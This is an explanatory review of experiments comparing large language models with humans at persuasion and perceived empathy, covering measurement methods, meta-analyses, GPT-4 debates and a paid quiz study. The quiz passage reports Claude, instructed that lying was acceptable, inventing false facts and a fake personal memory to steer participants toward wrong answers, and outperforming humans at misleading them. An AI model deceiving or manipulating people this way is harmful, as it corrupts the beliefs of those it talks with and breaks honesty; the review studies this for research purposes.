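# Evidence that large language models outperform humans at persuasion and at moral or empathetic communication

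## How persuasion and perceived empathy are measured

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text and can then reply to almost anything. People who talk with one usually call it a chatbot. A prompt is the text the model is given, including what the user types and any standing instructions that a company or researcher has placed before the conversation, which the user often can't see. Post-training is the training after the word-prediction stage that shapes how the model behaves, such as how cautious or pushy it is.

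Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have run many experiments comparing large language models with people at changing minds, answering patients, comforting strangers and giving moral advice. Nearly all are either persuasion experiments, in which researchers test whether someone's attitude or behaviour changed, or rating experiments, in which they ask readers what they think of a text. Both kinds of result often appear together in discussions of "superhuman" AI communication, although they measure different things.

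### The persuasion experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI can talk people into supporting a congestion charge in their city. She recruits 1,500 participants, probably online through a company such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rates the statement "My city should charge drivers to enter the centre" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). She then randomly assigns them to three groups of 500. One group talks with an AI that argues for the charge, and another talks with a human who argues for it. The third, the control group, chats with an AI about something else. Afterwards, all the participants rate the statement again.

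Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If chance alone decides who talks to whom, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. A difference at the end then comes from either the conversations or chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

Studies use a control group because people's answers can change when they see a question twice, either because they thought about it in between or because they clicked a slightly different spot on the scale. Some researchers show the control group nothing. Others use an active control, a conversation of similar length on a neutral subject, which also rules out the possibility that chatting with a pleasant chatbot makes people more agreeable in general. *DeliberationBench* (2026) assigned about a quarter of its participants to talk with a chatbot about travel.

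Here are some invented results:

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change | Effect (change minus control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 52 | 66 | 14 | 13 |
| Human persuader | 52 | 60 | 8 | 7 |
| Control chat | 52 | 53 | 1 | – |

The last column shows the persuasive effect, the average shift that a message or conversation causes beyond what happens without it. The effect is 13 points for the AI and 7 for the human, a gap of 6. Some studies compare an AI with a human but have no neutral group. These studies can measure the gap but not the two effects, so the same result could mean that the AI was strong and the human was moderately persuasive, or that the AI was weak and the human had no effect.

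An average effect also doesn't show how much individual participants changed. An average of 13 points could mean that everyone shifted by 13 points, or that a quarter of the participants shifted by 52 and the rest didn't shift.

### One result in several units

A press release could correctly describe that 6-point gap in several ways. It is 6 points on the scale. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, so if the SD is 30 here, the gap is also 0.2 SD (6 divided by 30). And since 13 is 1.86 times 7, the AI was "nearly twice as persuasive". A reader who sees only the last version will probably picture a larger difference than a group average of 66 instead of 60.

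Researchers use "percentage point" (pp) for two different quantities. On a 0–100 attitude scale, it means one point of the scale. When the outcome is a share, such as the share of people who would vote yes, it means one person in a hundred. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reported the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation as 0.36 SD, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and as 21 percentage points after recoding one question as a yes-or-no vote. With the invented study's SD of 30, an effect of 0.36 SD would be about 11 points on the 0–100 scale. The vote figure is much larger because it counts people who switched sides, and a modest change in attitude can switch many votes when many people are close to undecided.

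SD units exist so that researchers can compare studies that used different scales. The standardised mean difference is the difference between two group averages divided by the SD. The version that appears most often in this literature, Hedges' g, shrinks the figure slightly to correct for small samples:

g ≈ (average A − average B) / SD × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

where N is the total number of people in the two groups. With 40 people the correction takes off about 2%, and with 1,000 it hardly matters. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, used Hedges' g to pool twelve comparisons whose outcomes ran from a 101-point scale to a yes-or-no choice.

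Converting to standard deviations can make a treatment look stronger merely because the sample was more uniform. The same 6 points equal 0.2 SD where opinions spread widely (SD 30) and 0.3 SD where they cluster (SD 20). A common unit also doesn't mean that different outcomes measure the same thing. Hölbling and colleagues, for example, pooled support for policies, answers that participants chose in a quiz, and ratings of how effective a message seemed.

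Chance also affects the measured gap. With 500 people per group and an SD of 30, comparing only the final ratings would put the 95% confidence interval around the 6-point gap at roughly 2.3 to 9.7. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Adjusting for the ratings people gave before the conversation can narrow the interval considerably, because most of the spread in final ratings comes from disagreements that existed at the start. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the interval shrinks to about 3.8 to 8.2 with the same participants.

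Researchers long hesitated to ask the question twice because they feared people would stick to their first answer to be consistent, or would guess what the study was about. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared the designs in six studies and found that asking twice greatly increased precision with little or no bias.

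### The rating experiment

Much of the work on empathy, medical replies and moral advice uses a simpler procedure. Researchers collect situations that call for a response, such as a question to a doctor or a post from someone whose relationship is ending, and obtain a reply to each from a person and from an LLM. Readers then score the replies for empathy, quality or moral soundness, commonly on a scale from 1 to 5. Often each reader sees several replies of both kinds. This is efficient because researchers can compare scores from the same reader, but it also encourages readers to compare the texts directly, which people seldom do in ordinary life.

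Scores can depend on both a text's source (who wrote it) and its label (who readers are told wrote it). Researchers may label a text truthfully, leave the label off, or deliberately attach the wrong one. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used relationship advice written by people and by GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI. They told one group of readers that humans had written all of it, another that AI had, and a third nothing about who wrote it. Comparing AI-written with human-written advice under the same label shows the effect of the texts themselves, while comparing the same texts under different labels shows the effect of what readers think of machines. A study that uses only correctly labelled texts can't separate these effects.

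To measure perceived empathy, Festor and colleagues asked readers how much they agreed that the author seemed to detect the other person's emotional state, seemed to have had similar feelings or experiences, and seemed motivated to engage with empathy. These ratings measure how an author comes across. They don't measure whether the advice helped anyone or what the author felt, which is a philosophical puzzle when the author is an LLM.

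Most studies rely on third-party raters, who may judge a reply differently from the person in distress it was written for. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) draws on one of the few datasets with ratings from both. People who had described a difficult personal situation rated how heard the reply made them feel, and outside annotators later rated the same exchanges.

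### Why a high rating is weak evidence of persuasion or help

People can admire an argument without changing their opinion, or rate it highly because they already agreed with it. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, therefore treat perceived persuasiveness as a proxy, distinct from measured change in belief, attitude or behaviour. Another review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), describes the relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of arguments as relatively weak.

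A correlation between ratings and persuasion among readers of the same text does not show that higher-rated texts persuade more, though researchers sometimes cite such correlations in defence of ratings. Suppose that, among the readers of each of two leaflets, those who rate it higher also change their minds more. Leaflet A could still average 4.2 out of 5 and move its readers by 3 points, while leaflet B averages 3.8 and moves its readers by 6. Testing whether AI text persuades better than human text therefore requires measuring how much each changes readers' minds.

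Measures of empathy are even further removed from real outcomes than measures of persuasion. When a stranger rates a reply to a grieving person 4 out of 5, the rating doesn't measure whether that person slept better, called a friend or felt worse a week later. Even the recipient's own immediate reaction can be a misleading guide to lasting benefit. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) summarises a month-long trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which emotional conversations with AI lifted people's mood at once but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

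Ratings are still useful because how a text comes across matters, particularly in medicine, where a curt reply may discourage a patient from asking again. But higher empathy ratings show only that readers found the AI's replies more empathetic, and any claim about better care needs separate evidence.

### Demand effects, attrition and preregistration

Demand effects arise when participants work out what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. They are a natural concern in persuasion studies, because someone who rates a statement, hears ten minutes of argument for it and then rates it again can easily guess the study's purpose. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for the problem with more than 12,000 participants across five replicated experiments and found that telling some participants what the researchers expected barely changed the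 results. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, manipulated participants' beliefs about the researchers' aims in 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds on the distortion that averaged 0.13 SD.

That is small compared with the invented AI's full effect of 13 points, or 0.43 SD, but it would be a serious problem for an effect of 0.1 SD. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is probably safer than either comparison with the control group, because participants in both persuasion groups feel the same pressure to please the researcher, while control participants, who chatted about travel, feel none. Follow-up surveys also help, because people have little reason to keep humouring a researcher months later.

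Attrition is the loss of participants before the final measurement. It biases the results when the people who leave differ from those who stay, especially when this happens more in one group than another. For example, 50 of the 500 people in the AI group might find the chatbot irritating, not change their views at all, and close the window. If the average change across all 500 was 14 points, the average among the remaining 450 would be 15.6, which overstates how persuasive the chatbot was.

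Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants in each of four studies, and in two of the four the losses differed between groups. To account for this, they calculated Lee bounds. This method trims the group that retained more participants until the proportions match, once by removing the most favourable answers and once by removing the least favourable. The two results form a range, and the AI's lead was above zero even at the bottom of it.

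Researchers can also create the imbalance by excluding participants after assignment. Festor and colleagues dropped 288 of 931 participants who could not recall what they had been told about authorship, which left 268 people in the group with the AI label and 155 in the group without a label. The rule is reasonable because a label that nobody noticed cannot have had an effect, but after the exclusions, random assignment no longer guarantees that the label groups are alike. This is less of a problem for the comparison between human and AI texts, because each reader drew from a pool that mixed both.

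Preregistration means publicly filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. A researcher who tests twenty outcomes when there is no real effect can expect about one to pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, and without preregistration may build the paper around that one. Preregistration does not guarantee quality. Velez and colleagues preregistered their study and then listed six departures from the plan, so readers can at least judge those departures. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a study of post-training, was not preregistered because the researchers, by their own account, forgot, so readers must trust that the plan came before the data.

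### Four questions to ask of every study

To judge a claim that AI beats humans at persuasion or empathy, a reader needs the answers to four questions that the claim itself mostly leaves unanswered.

1. Compared with which humans? The human comparator may be a panel member typing for an hourly wage, a champion debater, a professional canvasser or a physician getting through a queue of messages. Their motivation and preparation matter as much as their job title. An AI that beats tired volunteers by 6 points might lose to someone who does this for a living.

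2. On what outcome? A rating, an attitude, a stated intention and a donation are different things, and success on one does not guarantee success on the next. As *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out, research in other fields has found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always correspond.

3. In what medium? Most of these experiments take place in writing, which suits a machine that composes a long paragraph in seconds and takes away a human's voice, face and standing in the community. The circumstances matter as well. A participant whom researchers pay to sit through an argument is a more captive audience than someone who opened a chatbot to plan a holiday.

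4. How long afterwards? Researchers usually take the second measurement within minutes of the first, and Noels and colleagues found that few go back to participants later. An effect of 13 points at the end of a conversation could be 10 points a month later, or nothing.

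## Single written messages: AI text against human text

The first experiments tested the simplest kind of persuasion, a short text that someone reads once. An LLM wrote one version, a person wrote another, and different participants read each. Researchers could run these experiments with models that were still poor at conversation, and a lot of real political communication takes the same form, such as leaflets, letters to newspapers and online posts.

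### GPT-3 against lay writers

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in November and December 2022, in the weeks around ChatGPT's release. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

In the first experiment, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words each to persuade a reader to support a total smoking ban in public places. Fifty people recruited on Prolific, all of whom already leaned towards the ban, received the same instruction. They were also told that future participants would read their messages and that the most persuasive writer would win $100. The second experiment repeated the procedure with GPT-3.5 and a ban on assault weapons. Each participant rated the policy on a 0–100 scale, read one randomly chosen message and rated the policy again, while a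 control group read about a topic such as the history of skiing.

| Policy | AI message against control | Human message against control | AI minus human (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.3 (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |

The third experiment had no human-written messages. It covered four more policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, and the AI messages moved readers by 3.2 points on average.

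Bai and colleagues reasonably concluded that AI and lay messages were similarly persuasive, but the messages had such small effects that even a large relative difference would have been hard to detect. On assault weapons, for example, the interval is consistent with GPT-3.5's messages having had anywhere from about a quarter to 1.3 times the effect of the human messages.

In a mixed approach, 300 people each read five AI messages and picked the one they thought would work best. On the smoking ban, the picked messages moved readers by 5.0 points, compared with 3.6 for AI messages chosen at random. Across both experiments, the gain from picking was 0.9 points, with an interval that just included zero (−0.01 to 1.88).

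About 94% of people who read an AI message thought a human had written it. On 0–100 scales, they still rated its supposed author as better informed (by 3.6 points), more logical (3.5), less angry (7.3) and much less inclined to tell stories (9.4) than the human writers. The texts did differ in these ways, as the human writers spoke from personal experience while the AI almost never used the word "I". The AI's messages were also longer, averaging 189 words on smoking to the humans' 158, so the comparison didn't isolate quality.

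In an exploratory analysis, the AI's messages worked better on people who already supported the policy. The effect was roughly 2.5 points larger for someone whose initial support was 80 than for someone whose initial support was 30. The human messages showed no such pattern, so some of the AI's effect probably came from making supporters more enthusiastic.

### GPT-4 against political consultants

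Prolific members competing for $100 are a weak human comparison group. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight people who worked, or had worked, on messaging strategy at US political consulting firms, and asked each to try their best to write a persuasive message of less than 200 words. The consultants produced 18 messages, three for and three against each of three statements: that US elections are rigged, that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration, and that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics.

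GPT-4 wrote messages of the same average length. The researchers either simply asked it for an argument or told it to use the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, without naming the party. In late 2023, 4,955 participants, split almost evenly between the parties, each read three messages or none and then gave their views.

When GPT-4 role-played in the style of the reader's own party, its messages were not significantly more persuasive overall than its plain messages, possibly because the imitation was poor. Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. The differences between GPT-4 and the consultants were larger. They are shown here as GPT-4's lead in percentage points, with negative numbers where the consultants did better.

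| The message argued that | Plain GPT-4 | GPT-4 in the style of the reader's party |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections are not rigged | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The top three rows are arguments associated with the American right, and GPT-4 did better than the human consultants on all three. None of the differences in the bottom three rows was statistically significant. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives, so GPT-4's entire advantage came from arguments the consultants presumably disagreed with. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, which is some evidence that they didn't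 put less effort into them. But it's hard for people to write a convincing case for something they think is false, and GPT-4 doesn't have that difficulty.

The left-leaning rows are the better test of AI against experts, and in those rows the two performed about equally well. Even this comparison may favor the AI. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that consultants often work in groups and over weeks, and may rarely write in this format. With only three expert texts on each side of each issue, one weak message could also noticeably change a row's result.

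Some researchers suspected that static messages were approaching a limit on how persuasive they could be. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) attributed the advantage of larger models to their writing coherently and staying on topic. A model that already does both reliably has little to gain from being larger. Hayes and Meader's conference poster *Leading and Misleading* (2026) reported that, given the same prompt, AI authors outperformed human authors on every measure, though by less on attitudes and behaviour.

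### Telling readers that an AI wrote it

Readers became more suspicious. In late 2022, about 5% of Bai's participants thought an AI had written their message. A year later, 25% of people who had read only the consultants' messages thought so. Several governments have considered requiring labels on AI-generated content, and the European Union's AI Act includes such a requirement, so it matters whether a label makes a message less persuasive.

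In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive, using a 2024 sample of 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message on one of four fairly obscure policies, such as importing prescription drugs or paying college athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert wrote it, and a third was told nothing about the author.

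Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. This is much more than in Bai's experiments, but the researchers deliberately chose topics on which few people hold firm views, and the figure is a raw before-and-after change because the study had no neutral control group. The label made little difference. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it.

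Most labelling laws would leave human text unlabelled, so the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label. The interval for that comparison does not rule out the label cutting the 9.7-point shift by nearly a fifth, which could matter across a whole electorate.

When Gallegos and colleagues dropped the participants who hadn't believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points (P = .063). That result is harder to trust because they removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. People who doubt that a human wrote something may be harder to persuade in general, so removing them could widen the gap by itself. Older participants responded about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

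The wording of the label may explain part of the null result. "Expert AI model" is flattering, and a plain "AI-generated" label might reduce persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

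Labeling a text as AI-written also seems to affect its credibility more reliably than its persuasiveness. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, pooled 30 experiments and found that readers considered news slightly less credible when they thought a machine had written it. Lin and Zhang found a similar drop in credibility among 433 readers of accurate science posts.

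Labels have a clearer effect on images than on text. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief by 0.21 and 0.25 SD in the claims that AI-generated images implied. This is likely because a photograph works as evidence that something happened, and a label removes that evidence, whereas learning who wrote an argument for paying college athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

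### Averaging the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The earliest large one on this question, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI was as persuasive as humans overall and somewhat worse at changing what people intended to do. The AI systems included smart speakers, robot journalists, virtual influencers, recommendation systems and AI doctors, according to a summary by CityU, the Hong Kong university where Huang works. The paper came out in August 2023, too early to reveal much about modern LLMs.

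Hölbling and colleagues restricted their 2025 meta-analysis to LLMs. They searched five databases up to 22 May 2025, screened 112 papers and kept seven, which together had 17,422 participants and twelve estimates. To qualify, a paper had to compare AI and human persuasion directly, in separate groups of people, and report enough statistics to calculate an effect. They dropped four papers that lacked these statistics and whose authors didn't supply enough of them. The search required a form of the word "persuade" in the title, so it may have missed relevant papers.

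These are the seven papers. Claude is a family of LLMs from the company Anthropic.

| Subject | LLM | Format | Estimates | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Single message | 1 | 4,116 |
| Vaccination | GPT-3 | Single message | 2 | 1,245 |
| Policies (Bai and colleagues) | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Single message | 2 | 1,608 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Single message | 2 | 734 |
| Political debates | GPT-4 | Conversation | 2 | 600 |
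| Political issues (a study by Chen and colleagues of what AI persuasion costs) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | 2 | 8,411 |
| Quiz answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | 1 | 708 |

Across the pooled studies, the average difference was g = 0.02 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09, p = .530), which is not statistically significant. This does not quite mean that AI and humans are equally persuasive.

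The method was random-effects pooling. A simpler method would assume that there is one true difference between AI and human persuasion and that the studies disagree only because of chance. Random-effects pooling assumes that each experiment has its own true difference, because GPT-3 writing about vaccines and Claude talking about a quiz are different things. These true differences are spread around an average, and the method estimates both the average and the standard deviation of the spread, written τ (tau). Each experiment then gets the weight

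weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of participants. For two equal groups with N people in total, v is roughly 4/N.

The results disagreed a lot, and Hölbling and colleagues' figures imply a τ of about 0.1 SD. With that value, Chen's larger experiment, with 4,511 people, counts only about twice as much as a debate experiment with 300. If τ were zero, it would count 15 times as much. The more even weighting makes sense if the goal is to average over settings, since even a perfect measurement of one setting covers only that setting. But it also makes the answer depend heavily on which settings researchers happened to study.

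I² measures how much of the disagreement is real. It is the share of the variation between results that chance can't account for:

I² = τ² / (τ² + typical v)

I² was 76% here, so about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments. I² doesn't show how big those differences are, because with enormous samples even trivial ones would push it close to 100%. Their size is given by τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 95% of them lie between −0.18 and 0.22. On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 30, that range runs from about 5 points worse than humans to nearly 7 points better.

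Seven points would be a large advantage for a single message, since the AI messages in Bai's experiments moved people by only 2 to 4 points in total. So even with an average difference of zero, AI could be much more persuasive than humans in some settings and clearly less persuasive in others. The narrow confidence interval shows only how precisely the average is known.

The average was fairly stable. It was not significantly different from zero whichever study Hölbling and colleagues left out, and it was 0.05 among the nine peer-reviewed estimates. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, an earlier version with eight studies and 20,184 participants, also found no significant difference. One standard test suggested publication bias (p = .018), but another found no sign of missing studies. The first result may come from a single small debate experiment with an unusually large AI advantage, in which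 GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent.

### Where AI does better

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the subject, or the format (a single message or a conversation) explained why AI's results relative to humans varied so much between settings. Taken one at a time, none of these factors was significant. For example, AI's result relative to humans was 0.05 SD lower in single messages than in conversations, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.10.

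When Hölbling and colleagues put all three factors into one model, the penalty for single messages grew tenfold, to 0.49 SD (p < .001), and the model explained 82% of the variation between studies. They warn that with so few studies, the model may be flexible enough to match the quirks of its data (overfitting).

The table of papers suggests the problem is severe. Each of the seven papers has its own combination of subject, model family and format (the analysis grouped the quiz and the propaganda together as "other"). The combined model has six adjustable parameters to describe those seven combinations, so it would fit well almost regardless of what caused the differences.

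One of its results is that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 by 0.22 SD, which would be surprising if true. But health is the only subject on which both models wrote single messages (on politics, GPT-4 appears only in conversations), so this result comes from comparing the vaccination paper with the health stories paper. The vaccination paper had readers rate how effective the messages seemed, while the health stories paper measured policy support and intentions. GPT-3's apparent advantage could easily come from this difference in measures.

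The evidence on format has the same weakness. GPT-4 is the only model that appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health, so we can't tell from these data whether conversation helped GPT-4 or whether it is more persuasive about politics. Assigning people to different formats within one experiment is a more reliable test. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) did this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* and found that neither interactive exchanges nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than one generic AI message. They compared AI with AI, though, so conversation could still widen the gap with humans if people are worse at persuading in conversation.

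The meta-analysis, in which seven of the twelve estimates involve single messages, is also out of date. Five of the estimates involve GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model included is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The search for studies ended more than a year before Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations.

No newer meta-analysis has clearly replaced the earlier one. The closest is in *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which describes an AI system that carries out meta-analyses automatically, including one on AI persuasion. Its list of studies overlaps with the earlier one and still relies on studies of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It also appears to list Bai's experiments twice, under different titles. If both entries went into the average, the system counted the same participants twice.

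## Debates and quizzes against ordinary people

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to a reader who disagrees with it. Two experiments from 2025 therefore tested LLMs in live text conversations and compared them with people recruited from the same online panel as the participants. One experiment used short debates on political and social questions, and the other used a quiz with cash prizes.

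### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and three colleagues had 900 Americans debate online against either another participant or GPT-4. The 30 possible topics included whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after arguing for a randomly assigned side. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. It took about ten minutes, according to FBK's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?* (2025), a notice from the Italian research institute where one of Salvi's co-authors works.

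The experiment varied three things, which together made 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions:

- The opponent was a human or GPT-4.
- The opponent either did or didn't see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
- The topic was one on which people tend to hold weak, medium or strong opinions.

These debates had no judge, though news reports often described GPT-4 as "winning" them. Each participant was both debater and audience, and an opponent counted as persuasive if the participant's own rating ended up closer to the opponent's side. *This House Debates AI* used the more familiar meaning of winning, with five outside raters giving a verdict on each of 100 debates between experienced human debaters and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model won 51.2% of them.

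Because sides were assigned at random, some participants spent ten minutes arguing against their own opinion while their opponent defended it. For them, "moving towards the opponent" could mean returning to, or hardening, a view they already held. The experiment had no neutral control group, so it measures only the difference between the kinds of opponent.

### What 81.2% and 64.4% mean

Both headline figures are for GPT-4 with the personal data. Compared with people who debated an ordinary human opponent, people who debated this version had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). In pairs of debates where the AI and the human weren't equally persuasive, the AI was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

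Odds are different from chances. If something has probability p, its odds are

odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose that 30% of people would move towards a human opponent. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.43 × 1.812 ≈ 0.78, which converts to a probability of 0.78 / 1.78, so the share of people who move rises from 30% to about 44%. Ticong's *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’* (2025) described the AI as "81% more likely" to shift opinions, which would mean a rise from 30% to 54%.

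The gap between the two readings depends on where you start:

| Chance with a human opponent | Chance at 81.2% higher odds | Chance if "81% more likely" were right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 18% |
| 30% | 44% | 54% |
| 50% | 64% | 91% |
| 70% | 81% | 127%, which is impossible |

With the 30% starting point, the confidence interval runs from 35% to 53%. GPT-4's advantage could therefore have been fairly small or very large.

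The row that starts at 50% gives the other headline figure, 64.4% (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). The two figures appear to be the same result in different forms, not two pieces of evidence. The second means that if we compare one debate with the AI to one with a human, leaving out ties, the AI is more persuasive 64.4% of the time. If the AI and humans were equally persuasive, the figure would be 50%. The confidence interval is roughly 56% to 72%.

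The 64.4% figure also covers only the pairs that had a winner. If 40 of every 100 pairs were ties, for example, the AI would have done better in about 39 and the human in about 21, so it would be false to say that "GPT-4 beat humans in 64% of debates". Salvi called the result "a landslide" in an interview for *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”* (Dolan, 2025). That seems too strong for a lead that could be as small as 56 to 44 even with ties left out.

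### Did the personal data help?

GPT-4 without the personal data did not do significantly better than human opponents. The published odds ratios imply that its odds were about 22% higher than a human's, which would raise a 30% chance to only 34%. Humans who received the data hardly benefited from it. According to Dolan, Salvi's explanation is that most people don't know how to tailor an argument on the fly. GPT-4 tailored the content of its arguments but not their style. On universal basic income, for example, it presented the policy to Republicans as good for growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

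Only a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data can show whether the data made it more persuasive. Many people instead concluded that it did because GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had the data. The original article did report a direct comparison, with P = 0.04, just under the usual threshold for significance. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that this was a calculation error and that the correct value was 0.07. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the interval ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher.

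Salvi and colleagues attribute this to small groups and large uncertainty. They may be right, since an interval that wide is compatible with a big benefit from personal data, but larger studies make a big benefit less likely. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 used up to nine personal attributes to tailor political messages. On average, the tailored messages worked no better than a well-written generic one. Personalisation also added little in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a series of experiments with 76,977 participants. The safest reading of Salvi's experiment is that GPT-4, given some personal data, persuaded people better than untrained humans did, for reasons that may have little to do with the data.

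The advantage was largest on topics where people had weak opinions. On the most polarising topics it was smaller and not statistically significant. Each group of topics contained only part of the sample, so GPT-4 may still have had an advantage on polarising topics, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a result on school uniforms would hold for abortion.

About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI, while those who debated a human guessed no better than chance. People who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. Perhaps people find it easier to concede when there is no human opponent who might gloat. But as FBK notes, people who had changed their minds may instead have decided afterwards that their opponent must have been an AI. Experiments that randomly label the source as AI or human avoid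 this problem, and in Gallegos's experiment with written messages, the label made little difference to persuasion.

The human opponents were ordinary panel members who argued without preparation and under a time limit, while GPT-4 doesn't need time to think of a rebuttal. Like the consultants writing right-leaning messages, they may also have been arguing for a side they didn't believe in. By contrast, people who argue online about school uniforms have usually chosen the topic because they care about it, and have chosen their side too.

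### A quiz with paid persuaders

Salvi also helped lead a second experiment, which gave the human persuaders more reason to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific in February 2025. (Other papers cite the study under Philipp Schoenegger, another of its lead authors.) The researchers randomly assigned 354 participants to be persuaders and 888 to take a quiz. Of the quiz takers, 354 had a human persuader, 354 had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 took the quiz alone.

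The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each, of three kinds:

- Trivia statements, such as whether the Beagle was the ship on which Darwin made his scientific voyage.
- "Illusion" questions, which paired the right answer with something that doesn't exist. One asked which civilisation lacked a written language, the Incan or the (invented) "Shiamesh".
- Forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks than it was that day.

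For each question, the computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders knew the right answers, except on forecasts, for which they saw the recent trend. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might or might not be helpful. They chatted with the persuader for two to three minutes per question and then answered.

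All participants received £5 for about half an hour. Bonuses of £10 each went to the 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a persuader, and the 25 most accurate who did not.

The researchers told Claude that this was a role-playing game, that its partner had consented, and that lying was fine. They also told it to write briefly and casually, with occasional typos. Claude complied fully, telling one quiz taker that Darwin had really sailed on HMS Endeavour and that it remembered studying this in a history of science class. A human persuader with the same assignment claimed that the ship was the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite dog.

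### Towards right and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues measured compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was arguing for:

| Persuader argued for | Claude | Human | Claude's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |

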